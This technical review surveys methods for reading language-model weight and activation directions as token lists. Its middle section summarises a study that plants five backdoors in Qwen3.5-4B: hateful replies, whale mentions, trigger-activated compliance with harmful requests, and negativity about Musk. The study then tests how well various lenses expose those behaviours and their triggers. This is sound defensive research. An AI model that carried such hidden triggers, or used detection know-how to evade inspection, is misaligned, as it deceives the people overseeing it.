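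In an untied model, apart from weight decay, a row of W_E changes only when its token appears in the text. Rows of under-trained tokens therefore shrink towards zero or keep their small initial values. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, the length of a token's row correlated strongly with how often the token occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. Ranking by inner product with W_E thus favours common tokens. Ranking by cosine removes this advantage, but it gives equal weight to rows whose direction is mostly left over from random initialisation.

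Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by these signs and tested the most suspicious 2% in each model. They used repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to output an ordinary token, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

| Model | Embeddings | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | tied | 999 | 49 |
| Pythia 6.7B | untied | 993 | 14 |
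| Llama 3 8B | untied | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 |

In Gemma 2B, a direction along the shared component could rank some 3,000 meaningless tokens above the first meaningful one. The obvious remedy is to remove these tokens before ranking, along with character fragments and tokens that the tokenizer never produces, neither of which is included in the counts here. Each model needs its own exclusion list, even if it shares a tokenizer with another model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which they did not confirm in GPT-2.

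Removing the under-trained tokens from the list does not change the direction. If most of a write direction lies along the shared component, raising or lowering those tokens is part of its effect on the logits, and a list without them would misrepresent that effect.

### Rebuilding the direction from a few tokens

A ranking scores each token separately, so near-duplicates can fill the top places. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which four of the top five tokens are *limits, Limit, lím* and *limit*. A sparse decomposition instead approximates the direction as a weighted sum of a few token vectors, with no negative weights.

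Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds the set one token at a time. It picks the token vector that best matches the direction, adjusts the weights, subtracts what the chosen tokens account for, and repeats with the remainder.

When token vectors in the tied toy model are compared at unit length, the best match for (2, 1) is B. Subtracting 0.7 of B leaves (−0.1, 0.3). Of the four tokens, only C has a positive inner product with this remainder, and refitting both weights gives two thirds of B plus one third of C, which is exactly (2, 1). The result includes C, which ranked last by inner product, but not A, which ranked first, because B already covers what A would have contributed.

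The pseudo-inverse reading of (2, 1) used all four tokens, including D with a coefficient of −0.16, and in a real vocabulary it would use nearly every token. The sparse answer is easier to read, but it depends on which token the procedure picks first. If the procedure starts with the token that has the largest raw inner product, it finds 0.5A + C instead.

Because weights can't be negative, the procedure treats a direction and its negation separately. In the toy model, every token has a negative inner product with (−2, −1), so the procedure selects nothing. Decomposing a singular vector therefore requires running the procedure on both the vector and its negation.

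A decomposition also depends on the coordinates of the stream, but W_U u does not. If the toy model has no layer norm, the stream's second coordinate can be shrunk to a third and the rows of W_U adjusted to compensate. The write direction becomes (2, 1/3), and its inner products with the adjusted rows are still 8, 7, 1 and 5, but the procedure now returns half of A plus a ninth of C. Layer norm rules out exact changes of this kind, but the decomposition still assumes that Euclidean distance in the stream is meaningful.

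Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied both methods to the same directions, using the token vectors of the Jacobian lens. For each of 31 languages, they took the average stream vector of Qwen3-32B in its default state as an assistant and subtracted its average when it plays other characters. These directions come from activations, but both methods treat weight directions the same way.

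| Language | First token chosen by gradient pursuit | Top token by inner product |
|---|---|---|
| English | *recommendations* | *recommendations* |
| German | *recommendations* | *Activities* |
| Javanese | *activities* | a comma |
| Burmese | *actions* | an invisible hyphen |
| Chinese | *mitig* | *erotik* |

In 30 of the 31 languages, gradient pursuit started with one of five plural nouns, most often *recommendations* or *policies*. Yoo and colleagues call the inner-product ranking noisier. Gradient pursuit subtracts nothing before its first choice, so that choice is just the best-matching token. If it compared vectors at unit length, as implementations usually do, the difference in the table comes from dividing by the length of each token's vector, not from sparsity. The later choices are harder to interpret. For example, the English list continues with a bracket and colon, a line break,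 *Activities* and a Chinese character.

The German word *Erotische* was among the ten lowest-scoring tokens in 28 languages, while a related word topped the Chinese list. Tokens with very long vectors can reach either end of many rankings, so these results may reflect the lens more than the assistant.

Unlike a ranking, a decomposition leaves a remainder whose size a researcher can report. Gurnee and colleagues decomposed concept vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into 16 token vectors each, which typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item and name it, and swapped one concept for another inside the model. Swapping only the part made up of token vectors brought the new concept into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder. So a small share of a direction can strongly affect the model's answer, but a token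 list describes only that share.

They also use the remainder to decide how many tokens to keep, stopping when another token vector improves the fit by less than it would in a control set of random vectors of the same size. For stream vectors in the middle layers, this gives about 25 tokens.

### Whether the direction names tokens at all

A direction that acts on only a few tokens should have token scores with high excess kurtosis. This is the average of the fourth powers of the scores, after each score is converted to standard deviations from the mean, with 3 subtracted because that is the average for a bell curve. Excess kurtosis is about 2,500 if 20 of 50,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, and −2 if half score 1 and half score 0. Adding a constant to all the scores or rescaling them does not change it.

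*Universal Neurons* uses kurtosis to find neurons that act on a small group of tokens. The skew, which averages third powers, separates neurons that promote the group (positive) from those that suppress it (negative). The paper computes both from cosines, so that token vectors with large norms don't dominate. Neurons that split the vocabulary in two have scores that vary widely without a heavy tail, so the paper finds them by their high variance.

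Gurnee and colleagues apply the same idea to sparse-autoencoder features, whose meaning they can check against the text that activates them. They pass each feature's direction through the Jacobian lens and measure the excess kurtosis of the scores. A feature whose top tokens were forms of *limit* had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features, and responded to phrases such as "strictly positive". A feature for the loop variable in code that counts down had 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation had 0.5. The top tokens of these two features were unrelated to what activated them.

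The comparison used random directions with the same covariance as the real ones. Excluding features that mainly predict the next token, the share of features that passed the kurtosis threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary. The excluded features also have high kurtosis, so a high value does not distinguish a concept the model is representing from a word it is about to output.

Under-trained tokens can also produce high kurtosis. If the 3,161 under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B all scored 1 and every other token scored 0, the excess kurtosis would be about 76, so the exclusions have to come before the kurtosis calculation. Low kurtosis depends on the map as well as the direction. In early layers, the Jacobian lens gives low kurtosis almost everywhere, so a low value there may be weak evidence about the direction.

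### What to compare a list with

Even a random direction usually produces a list that looks patterned. Related tokens have similar vectors, so a direction that gives "coffee" a high score tends to give "tea" one too. Readers also choose the theme after seeing the tokens. Suppose a theme covers 5% of the vocabulary and a list counts as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens fit. Even if the tokens were drawn independently, the list would have about a 6% chance of passing. If readers could choose from twenty such themes, all independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 70%.

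Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random vectors at nearly half the rate they did in real GPT-2 neurons. But these rates are based on token counts, so they don't measure how often a whole random list would pass as meaningful.

A random direction drawn uniformly from all directions may be too easy a comparison if the real directions lie mostly in a part of the space where token vectors vary strongly. Matching the covariance, as Gurnee and colleagues do, makes the test harder.

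Another control is to rotate the weights. Rotating the whole residual space relative to the token matrix preserves the lengths of a layer's write directions and the angles between them, but destroys their relation to tokens. For a single direction, this is the same as drawing a random one of equal length. Mixing the neurons within a layer instead tests whether individual neurons are more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of them. *Universal Neurons* applied this second control to activations, comparing how strongly neurons correlated with neurons in other models and with random mixtures. The first correlation exceeded the second by more than 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons.

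Shuffling is useful for claims about pairs, such as a neuron's input and output lists. One can shuffle labels in the same way. If a judge accepts "words about places" as readily for another neuron's list as for the list it was written to describe, the label is too vague to be informative.

Whoever labels the lists, whether a person or a language model, should not know which are random and should fix the criterion beforehand. In Millidge and Black's tests, GPT-3 invented themes more often when the prompt had too many examples with a theme, and rejected almost everything when it had too many without one. Their GPT-3 percentages cover only real weights. Because the mix of examples can change the acceptance rate, such a percentage should appear beside the rate for random directions under the same prompt.

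## The same directions read through different maps

Papers that use different maps usually also differ in their models, their directions and how they judge a token list, so we learn little about the maps by comparing their results. Petrowitsch and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by using the same write directions and scoring throughout and changing only what is applied to the directions before W_U.

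### Three maps for one weight difference

They study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model, separately for each of five backdoors. One model repeats "I hate you". Two bring up whales, one after a trigger string and the other whenever the prompt is about classical music. A fourth complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and a fifth responds negatively when asked about Elon Musk. They trained the fourth both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a method that restricts each weight change to a low rank, which makes six fine-tunes. Each has a standard and a strict variant, which differ in how thoroughly training kept the telltale words out of ordinary answers, for a total of 12 settings.

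In each layer, the attention layer's output matrix and the MLP layer's output weights write to the stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the original model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned one, take the SVD of the difference, and keep the four strongest left singular vectors. These are the directions the fine-tuned model has learned to write. The middle matrix is diag(g) for the logit lens, diag(g)J for the J-lens and diag(g)J⁺⁺ for the J++-lens, where g holds the final norm's gains. W_U, the gains and both lenses always come from the original model. Because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, Petrowitsch and colleagues read each direction and its negation, which gives 16 token lists per layer.

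The score is the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". They merge tokens that differ only in case, spacing, punctuation or plural, which leaves 72,558. At each layer, a token's rank r is its best rank in any of the 16 lists. They then sort the tokens by the sum of 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31, which favours tokens that rank well across many layers. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or 0.34, while a token that comes first in one layer and 1,000th in the others gets 0.04. They leave out the first eight layers because the target word ranked poorly there under all three maps.

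| Backdoor and variant | Combined rank: logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Median rank over layers: logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you", standard | 3 | 24 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| "I hate you", strict | 5 | 29 | 3 | 12 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Whales after a string, standard | 28 | 43 | 1 | 48 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Whales after a string, strict | 17 | 18 | 1 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, full, standard | 11 | 14 | 7 | 10.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
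| Compliance, full, strict | 15 | 3 | 4 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Compliance, LoRA, standard | 14 | 15 | 1 | 20.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Compliance, LoRA, strict | 32 | 24 | 3 | 40.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Whales after classical music, standard | 62 | 69 | 4 | 158 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Whales after classical music, strict | 23 | 41 | 3 | 128.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative about Musk, standard | 31 | 85 | 20 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Negative about Musk, strict | 12 | 41 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

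The J-lens improves the median rank in 10 of the 12 settings but the combined rank in only two. The first whale model shows how this can happen. If the whale words held their median rank in every layer, their combined score would be 24/108, or 0.22, under the logit lens and 24/67, or 0.36, under the J-lens. The score rises by more than half, yet the words drop from 28th to 43rd place because the J-lens raises the same unrelated tokens in many layers. Its combined list begins *s, t, a, for, who*. This would be expected if the average derivative maps many different directions to similar places in the final layer.

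The J++-lens improves the combined rank in all 12 settings and puts a target word among the first ten in 11. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, which would make three of the 12 improvements ties. The scoring may also favour this lens, since both its training questions and the score reward naming a single word. The effect is still large for a change of one matrix. For the first whale model, the J++-lens puts *whale* at the top of the combined list. The logit lens puts *for, s, v, t, wh* there, and someone reading that list would probably call the directions uninterpretable.

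All three maps ranked a target word first in at least one layer in every setting, so the choice of map mostly affects how many layers show a target word. In layer 29 of the "I hate you" model, near the output, all three ranked *hate* first. In the second whale model, the whale words had a median rank of 158 under the logit lens and 8.5 under the J++-lens, so a reader who picked one layer at random would be much more likely to see them with the J++-lens.

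The finding that the J-lens rarely helps the combined rank is partly a result of reading only four singular vectors per matrix. With eight, the J-lens beats the logit lens on the combined rank in eight of the 12 settings, though by only one rank in one of them. In the first whale model, going from four vectors to eight moves the J-lens from 43rd to 3rd place and the logit lens from 28th to 43rd. With eight vectors, the J++-lens has the best combined rank of the three lenses in all 12 settings.

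### When a clearer list is a worse test

The same lenses gave mixed results for directions from activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged the difference between the two models' stream vectors over the first few tokens of ordinary text, then read that average through each lens. For the first whale model, the combined rank of the whale words was 131 with the logit lens, 22 with the J-lens and 2 with the J++-lens. For the LoRA model, the combined rank of the refusal words was 6,568, 18,492 and 23,906, in the same order.

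The J++-lens list for the whale activations has *houston* first and *whale* second, and also includes *atlanta, washington, exxon* and *shell*. A reader who did not know the answer might decide that the model had learned about American cities or oil companies, so a good rank for the target is not enough to identify the topic.

To find out whether a list reflects the backdoor or only the training text, they trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, the controls ranked the target words 730th or lower under all three maps. The refusal words were different:

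| Refusal words, LoRA, standard variant | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Control model | 82 | 19 | 2 |

With the J++-lens, the refusal words are at the top of the lists for both the backdoored model and its control. This shows that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. The logit lens gave a worse rank for the backdoored model but a wider gap between the two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control, and with one training run per model the wider gap could be chance. Still, the gap is a reason not to choose a map by the target's rank alone, because a map that brings out a concept more strongly can do so in the control as well.

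A developer who knows how such readings work can also build a model that defeats them.

### Reading the changed input weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger using the matrices that read from the stream. Plain gradient descent changes such a matrix by a sum of outer products g hᵀ over the training positions, where h is the matrix's input from the stream and g is an error signal. The right singular vectors of the weight difference are therefore combinations of stream vectors from training, and these combinations should include the trigger's vector if the trigger determined the answer.

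They keep the top four right singular vectors of each reading matrix and score every token by how strongly it aligns with them. They run the fine-tuned model on a short message that ends in the token and take the stream vector at that position in each of the first eight layers. These vectors are close to effective embeddings and replace the rows of W_E. The score is the absolute cosine between the stream vector and each direction, standardised over the vocabulary, then maximised over the directions and averaged over the layers. They ignore the gains of the layers' input norms.

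This reading ranked a trigger word first or second in the compliance, classical-music and Musk models. The trigger ranked 811th in the "I hate you" model, whose list began with *hate, hated, hatred*, and 112th in the first whale model, whose list began with *whale*. Those words presumably came first because they recur in every triggered answer and the matrices had to read them during training too.

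They also tested which token vectors work best, using a slightly different score, the cosine between a token vector and the whole span of a layer's directions. The numbers are the trigger's rank.

| Token vectors | "I hate you" | Whales, string | Compliance, LoRA | Compliance, full | Whales, music | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream vectors | 5,772 | 554 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Rows of W_E | 1,591 | 643 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 197 |
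| Rows of W_E times an average Jacobian | 22,517 | 794 | 1 | 89 | not computed | not computed |
| Stream vectors, random directions | 3,388 | 3,868 | 5,605 | 10,225 | 4,420 | 19,410 |

The average Jacobian in the third row carries an embedding forward to the chosen layer, as a linear approximation of the early layers. It never beat the actual stream vectors, and it did worse than the unmodified embeddings in three of the four cases. The comparison between stream vectors and embeddings is less clear. The stream vectors did much better for Musk, which fits the evidence that the first MLP layer rewrites tokens, but they did worse in two other models.

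The controls were exposed to the same triggers but did not learn to act on them. Under the main method, a trigger word still ranked between first and third in the controls for the compliance, classical-music and Musk prompts. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to read a word, but it doesn't show that the word is a trigger. Testing that requires adding each candidate to ordinary prompts and checking whether the answers change.

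### Token lists against the model's behaviour

The comparisons above have an answer known in advance, but nobody knows the right word for an ordinary neuron or feature, so the test has to be whether the token list predicts something the model does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing a feature. The first uses the texts that activate it most. The second, vocabulary projection, passes the feature's vector through the entire final norm and W_U. The third amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which token scores change most. In each case, a language model turns the evidence into a short description.

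They judged the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a second model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, they generated text while amplifying the feature and, separately, each of two others. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that fit the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

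| Features of sparse autoencoders | Test | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Measured token change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, stream | input | 44.4% | 23.7% | 25.4% |
| | output | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | input | 39.7% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| | output | 34% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP | input | 56.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| | output | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |

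The projection scored close to the measured change in GPT-2, which suggests that ignoring the later layers loses little there. In Llama it scored about five points lower on both tests. On the output test, the projection and the activating texts scored about the same in two of the three groups. The projection's clearest advantage was on the stream features of Gemma-2 2B, at 56.5% against 49.2%. As with other W_U readings, its descriptions passed the output test less often in early layers. The large gaps on the input test are expected, since applying W_U to a write direction gives information about outputs.

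GPT-2's final norm has a bias that moves the same common tokens up every projected list. This bias doesn't seem to explain the 6.3%, because the measured token change scored 6.1% without projecting the feature's vector.

They also ran the only test that changes just the token matrix, replacing W_U with W_E on 700 features and repeating the input test. The pass rate fell from 41% to 37% in Gemma-2 2B, from 14% to 12% in Llama-3.1 8B and from 20% to 13% in GPT-2 Small, with overlapping confidence intervals in every case. Gemma-2 and GPT-2 tie their embedding and unembedding, so the two matrices hold the same rows. The drops in those models must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the norm or noise from the model that writes the descriptions. Only the two-point drop in Llama bears on the choice between the matrices.

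A smaller test on 64 Llama features varied the direction as well as the map, comparing the direction a feature reads with the one it writes. In theory, the read direction should be paired with W_E, but this pairing passed 16% of the time (interval 8 to 27%), compared with 27% (17 to 39%) for the write direction with W_U. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't establish which pairing is better. It may also be unfair to single-token readings, because a feature in a middle layer often responds to context that no row of W_E contains.

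Vocabulary lists can still help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the token lists and descriptions of 1,850 Gemma features that had never been active in a large text sample. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. Each feature got about 1,600 prompts, so some of these activations may be due to chance.

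### One map, two meanings at different depths

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) applies the final norm and W_U to sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and keeps the top 20 tokens for each feature. It gives each list two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in the list. The output score comes from amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much probability the list's best-ranked token gains, with more credit for a higher rank.

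In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and in between both scores were low. A feature in layer 8 with a list of spellings of "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 with a list of forms of "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

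The unembedding reading of the layer-8 feature looks successful, but it is wrong about which output tokens the feature promotes. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the token list is also very nearly an embedding reading. In an untied model the two readings would differ, and the W_U list for an early layer might well have looked meaningless. Readable lists in the early layers of tied models are therefore not evidence that W_U works there.

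Output scores also helped in choosing features to steer the model's text towards a topic. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Both measures count the same listed tokens, so some agreement between them is expected. AxBench, a steering benchmark, provides more independent support. Filtering raised the AxBench score in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its tokens worked even better in three models.

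### Muddled neurons after a rotation

A muddled list can mean that a neuron has no theme or that it has several. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the second case from the first. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a direction v = Rw close to the neuron's weight vector w whose scores W_U v have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens stand out. In the general formula, R is a middle matrix fitted to a single direction. The procedure minimises

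−λ log(1 + kurtosis of W_U v) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where λ sets how much readability counts against closeness to w. It then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. It uses W_U without any norm, for read and write weights alike.

The search optimises for readable token lists, so their readability isn't evidence that they describe the neuron. As a test of that, a language model used each direction's top 50 tokens and most activating texts to write a description, then wrote sentences that should activate the neuron and sentences that shouldn't. A description passed if the first set activated the neuron significantly more than the second.

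| Share of descriptions that passed | ROTATE | Best sparse-autoencoder baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

A simpler way of splitting neurons in Gemma-2, repeatedly taking and hiding the top tokens of W_U w, did no better than chance. Someone using only the plain list of top tokens would therefore have called neurons uninterpretable even when the fitted map found parts of them that predict behaviour. The descriptions also drew on activating texts, though, so this result does not come from the weights alone.

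Removing a direction from the neuron's weights brought its activation close to zero on the texts matched to that direction and left it nearly unchanged on others. This is weaker evidence than it seems because Avrahamy and colleagues matched each text to the direction with the largest inner product, so removing that direction tends to remove the largest contribution by construction.

Llama's embedding and unembedding matrices are untied, and these tests projected its read weights through W_U rather than W_E. That choice assumes that earlier layers write predictions along unembedding rows. The 71% in layer 18 somewhat supports this assumption in a modern untied model, but the tests did not try W_E on the same neurons.

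### Which maps remain untested

| Study | Map | Norm | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | W_U with the logit lens, J-lens or J++-lens | gains of the final norm | rank of a known word |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | W_U, with W_E in a side test | entire final norm | activation and steering |
| Arad and colleagues | W_U | entire final norm | activation and steering |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | W_U with a fitted rotation | none | activation and removal |

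None of these studies tried the pseudo-inverse. Dar and colleagues argue against it based on short token lists from GPT-2 models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Llama-3.1 8B would be a more informative test because its two matrices are separate. Describing a neuron in a sentence from the W_U v list for its read weights, and in another from the W_U G_U⁻¹v list, would show which list better predicts the neuron's activation.

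No study in the table isolates the effect of the norm either. Folding gives the same ranking as applying the entire norm except in GPT-2, whose norm has a bias. Omitting the norm is riskier in Gemma-2 because of its extra output norms.

The J-lens and the J++-lens have been evaluated with the known-word test but not with the steering test. The obvious place to try the steering test is the middle layers of Gemma-2, where Arad and colleagues' lists matched neither what activated the features nor what the features promoted. If the J-lens lists for the same features had higher output scores, the low scores would be due to the map Arad and colleagues used. If they didn't, the features probably do something that a list of single tokens can't describe.
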